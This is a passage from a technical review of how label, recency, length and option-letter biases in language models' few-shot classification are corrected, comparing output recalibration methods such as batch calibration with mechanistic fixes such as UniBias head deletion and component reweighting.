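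Renaming the answers from "neutral" and "hate" to "X" and "Y" also removed domain-label bias. But after domain-context calibration, the original names gave the best results of any pair. The associations that bias the model toward "hate" evidently also help it recognise hate speech, and correcting the outputs with an offset preserves that benefit.

### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Both methods can fail when the input is a pair of sentences. Zhou, Wan and colleagues, who proposed batch calibration, give the example of QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. In the content-free prompt, the question and the sentence are both "N/A". Because they match, the model tends to predict that the sentence answers the question. Dividing by the probabilities from this prompt then corrects for a bias that real inputs don't share. Random words also fail on QNLI, and Zhou and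 colleagues suspect this is because the model picks up chance relations between the two sets of words.

One way around the problem is to discard artificial inputs and look at how the model's outputs for real ones are distributed. Han and colleagues did this in prototypical calibration, which treats the outputs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one for each of the $J$ answers:

$$P(\mathbf{p}) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{p} \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

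Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of answer probabilities for one input, and $\alpha_j$, $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are the size, centre and spread of cluster $j$. An iterative procedure, run from many random starting points, fits the clusters to the answer probabilities for unlabelled inputs. A further step matches each cluster to an answer. The classifier then returns the answer whose cluster gives the new output the highest density.

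This method can do more than an offset because two bell curves of different widths may cross twice, so even with two answers it can set two thresholds instead of one. It works only if the outputs form one cluster per answer and the procedure finds those clusters.

Batch calibration keeps the offset and changes only how one estimates it. For a batch of $M$ unlabelled inputs, it subtracts each answer's average log-probability:

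$$\text{score}_y(x) = \log p_y(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_y(x_i)$$

The classifier returns the answer with the highest score. To correct for label bias, the method subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of real inputs. Because the inputs are real, this average includes the effects of the prompt, the label words and the task's vocabulary, but it also includes the evidence in the inputs. The subtraction is safe only if that evidence averages out, which requires a batch with a reasonable mix of answers.

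The three reviews from the earlier example are a favorable case for the method. Subtracting an average log-probability is the same as dividing by a geometric mean. For these reviews, the geometric means are 0.62 for positive, 0.22 for neutral and 0.09 for negative, which are close to the values for "N/A" and lead to the same three correct answers. The second batch contains only positive reviews, and its means are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

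| Batch | Review | Right answer | Model's probabilities | Divided by the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A | positive | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | **1.3** / 0.7 / 0.6 |
| Mixed | B | neutral | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 1.0 / **1.6** / 0.6 |
| Mixed | C | negative | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.8 / 0.9 / **3.3** |
| All positive | A | positive | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | **1.1** / 0.9 / 0.6 |
| All positive | D | positive | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.9 / 1.2 / **1.3** |
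| All positive | E | positive | 0.75 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 1.0 / 0.9 / **1.3** |

In the second batch, the correction turns two right answers into wrong ones. The model gives reviews D and E only a 0.10 probability of being negative, but that is above the batch mean of 0.08, so the division gives "negative" the largest ratio. Contextual calibration with the original "N/A" values would have classified both correctly.

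Zhou and colleagues compared all four methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model since superseded. Each prompt included one solved example for each possible answer. Some of the accuracies follow.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, film reviews | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| Small, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
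| Small, average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| Large, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 87.9 |
| Large, yes/no questions on a passage | 90.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 64.4 | 90.1 |
| Large, duplicate questions | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Large, average of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

All the corrections worked on film reviews, where the input is a single sentence. On QNLI, the two artificial-input methods lowered the small model's score by 16 to 24 points. They raised the large model's score by about 5 points, but batch calibration raised it by 23, so the artificial-input estimates were still far off.

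Prototypical calibration scored low on the yes/no questions, with a standard deviation of 22 points across five choices of solved example. Plots of its decision boundaries suggest that it sometimes fits clusters that don't correspond to the answers. It needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs before its results settled, while batch calibration did well with about ten.

Batch calibration lowered accuracy on some tasks. The clearest loss was on CB without solved examples, where the small model answered 48 of the 56 items correctly before the correction and 38 after it. Lopsided batches are one possible cause of these losses, but these experiments don't isolate their effect.

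For users who have labels, Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the subtracted average by a strength $\gamma$, chosen for its accuracy on 128 labelled examples per answer. A strength of 0 leaves the model uncorrected, and a strength of 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. In a test with a single set of solved examples, choosing the strength this way raised average accuracy over the 13 tasks only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but it raised accuracy on CB from 75.0% to 83.9%.

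### When every input has its own prompt

The methods so far estimate one offset per prompt. Many systems choose solved examples separately for each input, usually those most similar to it, so the bias varies with the labels and order of the examples. Averaging over a batch does not capture these differences, and contextual calibration needs three extra model runs for every input.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, published in June of that year, get the estimate from the run that the model performs anyway. As the model reads the prompt, it assigns a probability to each label just before that label appears. The surprise at example $j$, with text $e_j$, label $y_j$ and earlier examples $D_{j-1}$, is

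$$-\log P(y_j \mid e_j, D_{j-1})$$

A label's surprise is 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. In a Bayesian account of how a model learns from its prompt, a surprising label should change the model's expectations more than a predictable one. Tan and colleagues tested this by inserting one new example at a time into a fixed prompt. On four tasks with two possible answers, a more surprising example shifted the model further toward that example's label, whether the label was positive or negative.

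Their correction turns this into an offset for each prompt. Every solved example gives a list of numbers, one per possible answer. The entry for the example's actual label is $-\log P$, and the entries for the others are $+\log P$, so the signs show which label appeared. A small recurrent network reads these lists in order and produces an adjustment $a_y$:

$$\text{score}_y(x) = \log p_y(x) + a_y(\text{examples chosen for } x)$$

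The network learns from labelled examples. It gives two inputs with the same solved examples the same adjustment, however much their texts differ, so the method can correct only the part of the input-dependent bias that comes from the choice of examples.

The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.4% to 81.0% on eight tasks with three solved examples each. Batch calibration reached 78.8% without using labels. Linear probe calibration is a fairer comparison because it fits a single correction on labelled data, and it reached 79.6%. About half of the method's gain over the uncorrected model came from one task, MNLI, where accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.2%. Contextual calibration, rerun for every input, lowered accuracy on four of the eight tasks.

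Tan and colleagues also replaced every surprise with +1 or -1, which left the network with only the order of the labels. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, scores fell by less than one point on film reviews, a paraphrase task and QNLI, and rose slightly on MNLI. On those tasks, most of the useful information was in the sequence of labels, which anyone can read from the prompt.

They found one clear difference from GPT-3. The Qwen models tended to move away from the most recent label, the opposite of the recency bias GPT-3 showed in 2021. A rule that always lowered the score of the last example's label would have made the Qwen models' bias worse, but methods that measure the bias afresh don't depend on its direction.

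### Labels that are longer than one token

All the methods above compare single tokens. Zhao and colleagues scored only the first token of a longer label, which makes "very positive" and "very negative" indistinguishable. Scoring the whole label introduces another bias. The probability of a label $y$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

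Each additional token multiplies a label's probability by a number below one, so the model favors short labels over long ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) showed that the obvious remedies fail. One is to take the $n$-th root of the probability of an $n$-token label, which gives the average probability per token. But later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones. For example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", so the model then chooses labels of this kind too often.

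Contextual calibration on whole labels fails more severely. The log of its ratio is a sum over the label's tokens, so many small changes can add up to a large score for a long label. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B had to label an enthusiastic review, and the options included a long passage from *A Tale of Two Cities*. Contextual calibration raised the passage's probability from $10^{-14}$ to 0.99.

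Normalized contextual calibration combines the two remedies by taking the root first and then dividing by the content-free value. With a single content-free string, the score is

$$\text{score}_y(x) = \frac{1}{n_y} \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \varnothing)}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of tokens in the label. In the demonstration, this gave the right answer, "very positive", a probability of 0.81 and the Dickens passage 0.04. Because $n_y$ differs between labels, the correction is a scale and an offset for each answer, but the scale comes from counting tokens and needs no labelled data.

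The same change fixed the other methods. With five solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B had the following average macro-F1 on eight tasks with multi-token labels:

| Correction | Whole-label probability | Normalised by length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Contextual | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Domain-context | 17.7 | 65.6 |
| Batch | 22.2 | 65.9 |

The left-hand column makes the original methods look somewhat weaker than they are, because their inventors designed them for single tokens and avoided long labels. Still, a user who extended them to long labels in the obvious way would get the same collapse. Length normalisation alone adds almost nothing, so the gain comes from the combination.

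Normalized contextual calibration lowered the score on news topics from 83.8 to 78.0 and on five-grade sentiment from 42.3 to 38.2. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these tasks have so few labels that the prompt already shows all of them, which leaves less bias to correct. But normalized batch calibration scored 83.8 and 49.5 on these tasks, which suggests that the content-free strings used in contextual calibration partly caused the drops, although scores varied by several points with the choice of examples.

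The method also requires more access to the model's outputs than the earlier ones, because it needs the probability of every token in every label. Commercial services that report probabilities at all typically do so for only the 20 most likely tokens.

### Predicting failures without opening the network

Researchers found and repaired these failures without examining any attention heads or feed-forward vectors. In most cases they saw a poor score first and explained it afterward, but a user can turn their explanations into checks to run on a new task before collecting any labeled examples. The user can read the filled-in template to see whether "N/A" will match itself, and count the tokens in each label to see whether length will matter.

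Measuring domain-label bias requires only unlabelled texts. On the datasets where Fei and colleagues found high domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, and contextual calibration often made the results worse.

These checks can flag a whole dataset, a template or a label, but they can't identify the tweets the classifier will still get wrong after the correction. A mechanistic explanation could add the most by identifying those tweets.

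## The same label bias, removed at attention heads and feed-forward vectors

UniBias, a 2024 method, tries to remove the biases of few-shot prompts by finding and deleting the parts of the network that produce them. Zhou and colleagues (not the group behind batch calibration) searched Llama-2 7B for the causes of these biases, built the method, and compared it with three output corrections on 12 tasks.

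### Two biases traced to components

To study common-token bias, Zhou and colleagues examined the feed-forward vectors without giving the model any input. They projected every vector onto the vocabulary with the logit lens, then summed each label word's logits over the vectors where label words ranked among the top ten tokens. "Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The gaps in totals and answers were both wider for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", the second word had the higher total and was the more frequent answer.

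Three word pairs are a small sample, and the totals ignore the weight that a layer gives each vector when it processes a prompt. But later work also found that a model's preference for a label word can exist before it reads any input. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied prompts on which a model gives nearly the same label to every input. Their five models included Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They reduced the prompt to a bare "Answer:" and measured which label word had the higher logit. That word predicted which label the model favored in 28 of 37 cases of collapse. Word frequency predicted it in only 7 of the 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, so "common-token bias" may be a misleading name.

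To study recency bias, Zhou and colleagues used a prompt with one positive and one negative example and 40 test sentences, half of them positive. Head 29 in layer 16 gave much more attention to the last example, whatever the right answer was. It did the same when they swapped the examples, and its projected output favoured the last example's label. Head 19 in the same layer gave both examples about equal attention on average, but usually more to the one whose label was right for the test sentence. Its attention alone would have classified 35 of the 40 sentences correctly.

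Within a single prompt, the last label never changes, so head 29 pushes every input in roughly the same direction. Swapping the examples reverses the push. An offset fitted to the first order would then make the bias worse, while deleting the head would remove the push in both orders. In principle, this is an advantage of knowing the mechanism. But the experiment measured only attention weights and projected outputs, which do not show how much of the model's recency bias would disappear without this head.

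### How UniBias chooses what to delete

The procedure needs a small support set, by default 20 examples per class from the task's training data.

1. Run the model on the support set with the chosen prompt. Project each feed-forward vector onto the label tokens and record its weight for every example. For each attention head, project its output at the last token before the answer.
2. Keep the components that concern the labels at all. This relatedness criterion requires the sum of a component's label logits to exceed a threshold.
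3. Of these, keep the components that favour some labels over others. The bias criterion measures how far the label logits deviate from their average.
4. Of these, keep the components that hardly respond to the input. For a feed-forward vector with weights $m$, the low-variance criterion requires the standard deviation of the weights, divided by their mean, to stay below a threshold: $\sigma(m)/\mu(m) < t$. For a head, it applies a weighted sum of the same ratio over the label logits.
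5. Try all combinations of thresholds from a grid. Choose the combination whose deletions make the average label logits on the support set most nearly equal.
6. Set the selected components to zero for all later inputs.

Many settings in the grid give the same result. On SST-2, 80 combinations of thresholds for feed-forward vectors produced only four different sets of vectors. The labels of the support set matter little, since they are used only to represent each class equally. On balanced datasets, about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked as well as 20 labelled ones.

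### Accuracy on 12 tasks

Zhou and colleagues gave each model one solved example per class and repeated every test with five different sets of examples. The table shows average accuracy and then the larger model's results on some individual tasks.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 12 tasks | 67.07 | 68.49 | 68.70 | 66.81 | 70.46 |
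| Llama-2 13B, 12 tasks | 72.54 | 73.06 | 72.08 | 72.56 | 75.51 |
| 13B, COPA (cause or effect) | 67.50 | 75.20 | 71.00 | 76.80 | 83.20 |
| 13B, WiC (word meaning) | 54.48 | 50.63 | 49.72 | 55.67 | 57.93 |
| 13B, RTE (does one text imply another) | 76.10 | 71.99 | 66.21 | 75.31 | 78.23 |
| 13B, MMLU (exam questions) | 53.53 | 50.84 | 51.81 | 45.50 | 53.55 |

On each of the two models, UniBias had the best average score and was best or tied for best on eight of the 12 tasks. It also came first on the older GPT-J and GPT2-XL.

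On the 13B model, most of UniBias's advantage over contextual calibration comes from three of the 12 tasks. COPA, WiC and RTE account for 21.5 points of the 29.4-point total advantage, and the other nine tasks average 0.9 points each. COPA has only 100 test questions, and contextual calibration's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the five sets of examples. On WiC and RTE, more than half of the advantage arises because contextual calibration lowered accuracy by about four points on each. On MMLU, UniBias did not change the uncorrected score and beat contextual calibration only because contextual calibration lowered it.

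The three tasks that account for most of the advantage each combine several pieces of text in one input. Calibrating with artificial strings can fail on such inputs, as it did on QNLI. Batch calibration, which appeared in 2023, avoids this problem but was not one of the baselines. The results therefore don't show whether UniBias outperforms output recalibration in general or only the versions that handle these inputs badly.

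UniBias also made accuracy more stable across different examples, example orders and prompt formats. The uncorrected 7B model's accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points, and with UniBias it varied by less than four. Output corrections have a similar effect. On SST-2, the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 6.0 points to 1.2 with domain-context calibration and 0.6 with UniBias. On RTE, it fell from 7.3 to 2.1 with domain-context calibration but only to 6.4 with UniBias. Except in one experiment with a shared list of heads, Zhou and colleagues ran a new search for each prompt, so the stability doesn't show that one set of deletions suits many prompts.

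### Why deleting a constant resembles subtracting one

The low-variance criterion selects components that act much like an offset inside the network. Deleting them should therefore give answers similar to those from recalibrating the outputs, and we can work out how similar.

Take a task with two answers, and let $s(x)$ be the label logit of "positive" minus that of "negative". Let $d(x)$ be what one component adds to this difference. Split it into its average over the inputs, $\bar d$, and the remainder $\delta(x)$. If deleting the component has no other effect on the network, the new score is

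$$s(x) - d(x) = \big[s(x) - \bar d\,\big] - \delta(x)$$

The part in brackets is what the classifier would give after subtracting an offset of $\bar d$ from its outputs. The two classifiers can disagree only on inputs where

$$\big|s(x) - \bar d\,\big| \le |\delta(x)|$$

In the following made-up example, the component adds 2 on average and never deviates from this by more than 0.1.

| Input | Original score | Component adds | After deletion | After an offset of 2 |
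|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.50 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 2.1 | -1.10 | -1.00 |
| D | 1.95 | 1.9 | 0.05 | -0.05 |

The original classifier labels every input "positive". Both corrections change the label for input C, and they give different labels only for input D, which is almost a tie. With a remainder of at most 0.1, their labels can differ only where the offset-corrected classifier gives "positive" a probability between 47.5% and 52.5%.

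When several components are deleted, their remainders add up. If 50 components each have a remainder with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.7 if they vary independently and 5 if they rise and fall together. The low-variance criterion measures variation relative to the average, so a vector with a large average effect can pass even if it varies noticeably. Some of that variation may be evidence about the right answer, which an offset preserves but deletion removes.

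UniBias also resembles batch calibration in how it chooses thresholds. It keeps the deletions that bring the average label logits closest to equal, while batch calibration makes the average scores exactly equal by subtracting each label's average. UniBias can choose only from the few sets of deletions its grid produces, and its rule does not directly select for accuracy.

An ablation in the same study is consistent with this account on SST-2. Deleting only feed-forward vectors or only heads raised the 7B model's accuracy from 87.2% to 94.2%, and deleting both raised it to 94.5%. The gains would normally add up if the two deletions fixed independent problems, but either deletion alone could produce most of the gain if both moved the same badly placed threshold. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, nearly all of the gain came from deleting heads. Accuracy rose from 72.9%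 to 73.0% without the feed-forward vectors, 80.7% without the heads and 80.8% without either.

Zhou and colleagues' appendix offers what they call a theoretical analysis of why deletion works, but it contains no derivation. They argue that different prompts bias the model in different directions and to different degrees, and that UniBias makes the model less sensitive to the prompt by removing the causes of bias inside the network. They add that biases nobody has yet named must also originate in the attention heads and feed-forward vectors, since these contain nearly all the model's parameters. But almost everything a language model does originates there, including biases that a single offset would remove. Their argument is a reason to expect biased components to exist, but not a reason to expect deleting them to work better than subtracting their average effect.

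One could test this by measuring how far the deletions shift the average label logits, applying the same shift to the intact model's outputs, and comparing its predictions with those of the edited model on each input. If they nearly always agreed, the deletion would be an offset in practice. Comparing AUC before and after the deletions would also help, because an offset leaves it unchanged. The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

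### Where deletion and subtraction come apart

The derivation assumed that the component's removal changes nothing else, but two features of a transformer violate this.

One is the normalisation just before the output. In Llama and Mistral models, this step divides the final state by its root mean square $R(x)$ and then multiplies each entry by a fixed number, $\gamma$. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, use this to split the logits exactly into contributions from components. If component $j$ adds the vector $z_j$ to the running state and $U$ is the matrix of output vectors, its contribution is

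$$g_j(x) = U\left(\frac{\gamma \odot z_j(x)}{R(x)}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Deleting the component changes the root mean square to $R'(x)$, and the new score is

$$s'(x) = \frac{R(x)}{R'(x)}\,\big(s(x) - d(x)\big)$$

The factor in front is positive, so it doesn't change the answer. But $R(x)$ also affects $d(x)$. A vector that would add 6 to the score before normalisation adds 3 when $R$ is 2 and only 2 when $R$ is 3. UniBias applies its criteria to the vectors before this division, so a component that looks constant before the division may still shift the score more for some inputs than for others.

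Later components that read the deleted one can cause larger differences. Suppose a component adds exactly the same vector $v$ to the running state $h(x)$ for every input. To first order, deleting it gives

$$s'(x) \approx s(x) - \nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla s$ measures how the score responds to small changes in the state, both directly and through all the later layers. That response depends on the input, so the effect of deleting a constant vector can vary greatly from one input to another. A component in the last layer can affect the score only directly and through the normalisation, but head 29 is in layer 16 of 32, so it can also act through the layers after it.

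Guo and Yuan's measurements suggest that the direct route may matter most for some models. They applied the logit lens after every layer of Llama-3-8B and found almost no preference between the label words until the last few layers. The preference peaked between layers 29 and 32. A bias that arises this late passes through few other components before it reaches the output. However, the logit lens can miss information that a middle layer represents in another form.

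Chang and colleagues provide some evidence that indirect effects matter. They calculated how accurately each component of Llama-2 7B would classify by itself and deleted the 50 worst. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.3% on SST-2 and from 68.9% to 65.4% on RTE, and it rose slightly on two other tasks. Many of the deleted components do worse than chance, so removing their direct contributions from the sum should usually raise accuracy. Some of them may therefore have been supplying later layers with useful information. The drop on SST-2 is weak evidence, though, because the uncorrected model's accuracy on that task had a standard deviation of 18 points across prompts.

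The indirect effects of a deletion could correct input-dependent bias that an offset cannot correct, but they could also damage unrelated abilities. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), which concerns gender bias, proposes a narrower intervention that subtracts only the part of a head's output that lies along a few bias directions. For a constant answer bias, the corresponding repair would subtract the component's average output and keep its variation. Ignoring normalisation, the direct effect of that repair would be exactly an offset.

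### Reweighting components

Chang and colleagues studied Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-Instruct-7B and Llama-3-8B on eight classification tasks. They treated each attention head and each whole feed-forward layer as a component, so Llama-2 7B has 1,056 components. Between 22.8% and 29.7% of components, depending on the model, gave the same label to every input in the test set. The share was higher on tasks with two answers. In Llama-2 7B it was 44% on WiC and 12% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options.

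When all the solved examples in the prompt were positive, the component most biased toward "negative" still gave that label to every input, and the component most biased toward "positive" did the same when all the examples were negative. But the percentages don't show how much of the model's bias these components cause. A component that adds almost nothing to the logits counts as label-biased if it always favors the same label, and components that favor opposite labels can cancel out. A component that adds between 1 and 3 to the "positive" logit also counts, although that variation may carry useful evidence.

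Instead of deleting components, Chang and colleagues gave each one a weight and learned the weights from labelled examples:

$$z_y(x) = \sum_j w_j\, g_{j,y}(x)$$

All weights start at 1, as in the original model. Training lowers the classification error, while a penalty on the size of the weights pushes unhelpful ones toward zero. The method changes only the direct contributions, so later components receive the same states as before. Since many components make nearly constant contributions, changing their weights can have roughly the same effect as an offset. Unlike an offset, the weights can also strengthen components that separate the inputs well.

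The study includes a good control. Out of 24 labelled examples, three or four went into the prompt, and the rest served to train either the component weights or a single weight for each answer's output probability. The output weights amount to an offset as long as they are positive. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Short prompt, uncorrected | All 24 examples in the prompt | Fitted output weights | Fitted component weights |
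|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Component weights did better than output weights on all four models, and each difference was statistically significant. But output weights alone produced most of the improvement over the short prompt. Component weights added 2.1 points on Llama-2 7B and 0.5 on Llama-3-8B, the newest of the four.

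Most of the additional gain came from two tasks with more than two answers. On news topics, component weights beat output weights by 9.7 points with Llama-2 7B and 2.8 with Llama-3-8B. On MNLI, which has three answers, the advantages for the same models were 3.4 and 1.4 points. On the five tasks with two answers, the advantage averaged 0.8 points for Llama-2 7B and about 0.2 or less for the other models. A control that also fitted a scale for each answer, as Gundem and colleagues do, might have narrowed the gap on news topics and MNLI.

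This is a better fix from the same data, but the improvement comes more from access to the internal states than from an explanation of the bias. The training procedure doesn't require knowing which components are biased or why.

Chang and colleagues investigated why some heads do worse than chance. On SST-2, three of the five worst heads in Llama-2 7B attended to the labels of the solved examples, and on more than 70% of test inputs they attended most to the correct label. But the more they attended to "positive", the less their output favoured that word, with correlations between -0.89 and -0.97. These heads evidently detect the right answer but push the output away from it. A negative weight would turn their output into useful evidence, which no offset can do. The explanation did not extend to other tasks, where the worst heads mostly attended to question marks, line breaks or the marker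 that opens the text.

### Attention as a source of majority-label and recency bias

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, explain more specifically how a few-shot prompt creates bias. They replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar" so that the words' meanings would not affect the results. Each prompt contained two examples of each label, and they tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sets of sentences.

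Twelve heads in each model mattered most, about 1% of the total. Six promoted "foo" and six promoted "bar". Deleting the six "foo" heads from Llama-7B cut its accuracy from 86% to almost zero on inputs whose right answer was "foo" and raised it from 89% to 99% on the others. The model now answers "bar" nearly every time, so the rise to 99% does not reflect better classification. Deleting components that carry evidence for one label can therefore create an answer bias as strong as any that UniBias is meant to remove.

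Yu and Ananiadou compare each head to a pair of towers, a type of network with two branches whose outputs one compares for similarity. One branch, the query, represents the new input. The other, the key, represents each solved example. The head gives more attention to examples that resemble the input and copies their labels into the running state in proportion. If $q_i$ is the similarity between the input and example $i$, and we ignore attention to anything except the labels, the attention to example $i$ is

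$$a_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}}$$

Majority-label bias follows from this sum. In the simplest case, the input has the same similarity $q_f$ to all $n_f$ "foo" examples and the same similarity $q_b$ to all $n_b$ "bar" examples. Then

$$\log \frac{\text{attention to foo}}{\text{attention to bar}} = q_f - q_b + \log\frac{n_f}{n_b}$$

With one "foo" example and three "bar" examples, the last term is about -1.1. Even if an input's similarity to the "foo" example is 1 higher than its similarity to the "bar" examples, "bar" will still get more attention. But the term is the same for every input, so an offset can correct the bias. The effect of an extra example varies between inputs only when examples with the same label differ in their similarity to the input.

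For recency bias, Yu and Ananiadou propose that the similarity also depends on position, which gives later examples a higher $q_i$. When they removed the positional term from the 12 heads, attention to nearby examples fell and attention to distant ones rose. The order of the examples still had some effect, which they attribute to earlier layers, where position also affects what information the last token receives from each example. If so, intervening on the 12 heads can remove only part of the bias.

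They then tried to reduce majority-label bias by amplifying the contribution of the rarer label's examples and adding it to the final state. The change in accuracy caused by unequal numbers of examples fell by 29% in Llama-7B and 15% in GPT-J, an average of 22%. To reduce recency bias, they removed the positional term from the 12 heads. The variation in accuracy between example orders fell by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J, an average of 17%.

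So about four fifths of each bias remained. The treatment's effects also varied, and on financial news it increased GPT-J's majority-label bias. Neither test included an output correction, so they don't show whether the mechanistic repair works as well as one. They do support the causal account, because intervening on the proposed cause moved the bias in the predicted direction.

### Evidence from newer models

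There appears to be no direct comparison of UniBias with batch calibration on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used UniBias as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in tasks where the model chooses between listed options. They report that their method outperformed strong baselines. It retrains the model to give the same answer when the options are reordered, so its success doesn't show how UniBias's deletions compare with batch calibration's offset. They also warn that masking heads may remove useful features and weaken general reasoning.

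Guo and Yuan tested how well output corrections work on their own. They examined 86 combinations of a model and a pair of label words, with eight solved examples in the prompt. In 45 of these, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

The return to balance is unsurprising, because subtracting the average centres the scores on zero and half of the test inputs belonged to each class. The 36 recoveries of accuracy are stronger evidence. In those cases the model still separated the inputs well, but a single constant offset in its scores had hidden this. Batch calibration removed the offset without locating its source.

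In the remaining nine cases, the centred scores carried no information about the input. Deleting a constant component would probably not help either, to the extent that the component acts as an offset. Reweighting components might help if some of them still separate the inputs. Chang and colleagues found such components in Llama-2 7B, including for prompts on which the full model performed near chance.

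## Option letters and option order in multiple-choice questions

In ordinary multiple-choice questions, A nearly always comes first, so option-letter bias and option-position bias can't be told apart. Their combined effect on accuracy can be large. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested models on the exam benchmark MMLU with the right answer moved to the same place in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the right answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%).

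### Separating the letter from the position

Zheng and colleagues measured the bias by grouping questions by the letter of the right answer and calculating the share the model got right in each group. Their measure, called the spread here, is the standard deviation of these shares in percentage points. Unlike a count of how often the model picks each letter, the spread does not grow merely because a benchmark has more right answers at C.

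They then changed the prompt in two ways. In one experiment, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Because any letter could now appear in any position, a preference for a position would no longer look like a preference for a letter. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, so a preference for a place in the list could come only from its position.

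For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the spread on MMLU was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. The bias therefore depended on the letter far more than on the position. The spread on MMLU rose to 6.1 when the model was told that the options were in random order.

Removing the letters also reduced the spread in most of the 19 open models, but some were irregular:

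| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, no letters | CommonsenseQA, letters | CommonsenseQA, no letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 19.9 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, the two Llama-2 models became more biased when the option letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models' letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters. This is evidence against the explanation that some letter was more often correct in the training text.

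This explanation is causal, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, and it required no access to the network. But removing the letters also changed how they scored the answers. They compared the probabilities of single tokens in the open models when the options had letters, but the length-adjusted probabilities of whole option texts when they did not. This change in scoring may account for some of the fall in the spread.

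Removing the letters is also an unreliable fix. Without solved examples, it lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC-Challenge and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. With five solved examples, it raised average accuracy on the same benchmarks by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points.

### PriDe: dividing out a letter prior

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, assumes that each letter's probability is the product of a preference for the letter and a preference for the option beside it. For a question $q$ with option $o(i)$ at letter $i$,

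$$P(i \mid q, \text{order}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, L_i(q)\, C_{o(i)}(q)$$

Here $L_i$ is the letter prior, $C_{o(i)}$ is the content term, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The letter prior also includes position bias, because each letter normally has a fixed position. The method has four steps.

1. Pick a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all $n$ rotations of its $n$ options.
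2. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations. Each option stands beside each letter exactly once, so the content terms add the same amount to every letter. The softmax removes that common amount and leaves the letter prior:

$$L_i(q) = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log P(i \mid q, r)\right)$$

3. Average these priors over the chosen questions.
4. Ask every remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior and return the letter with the largest result.

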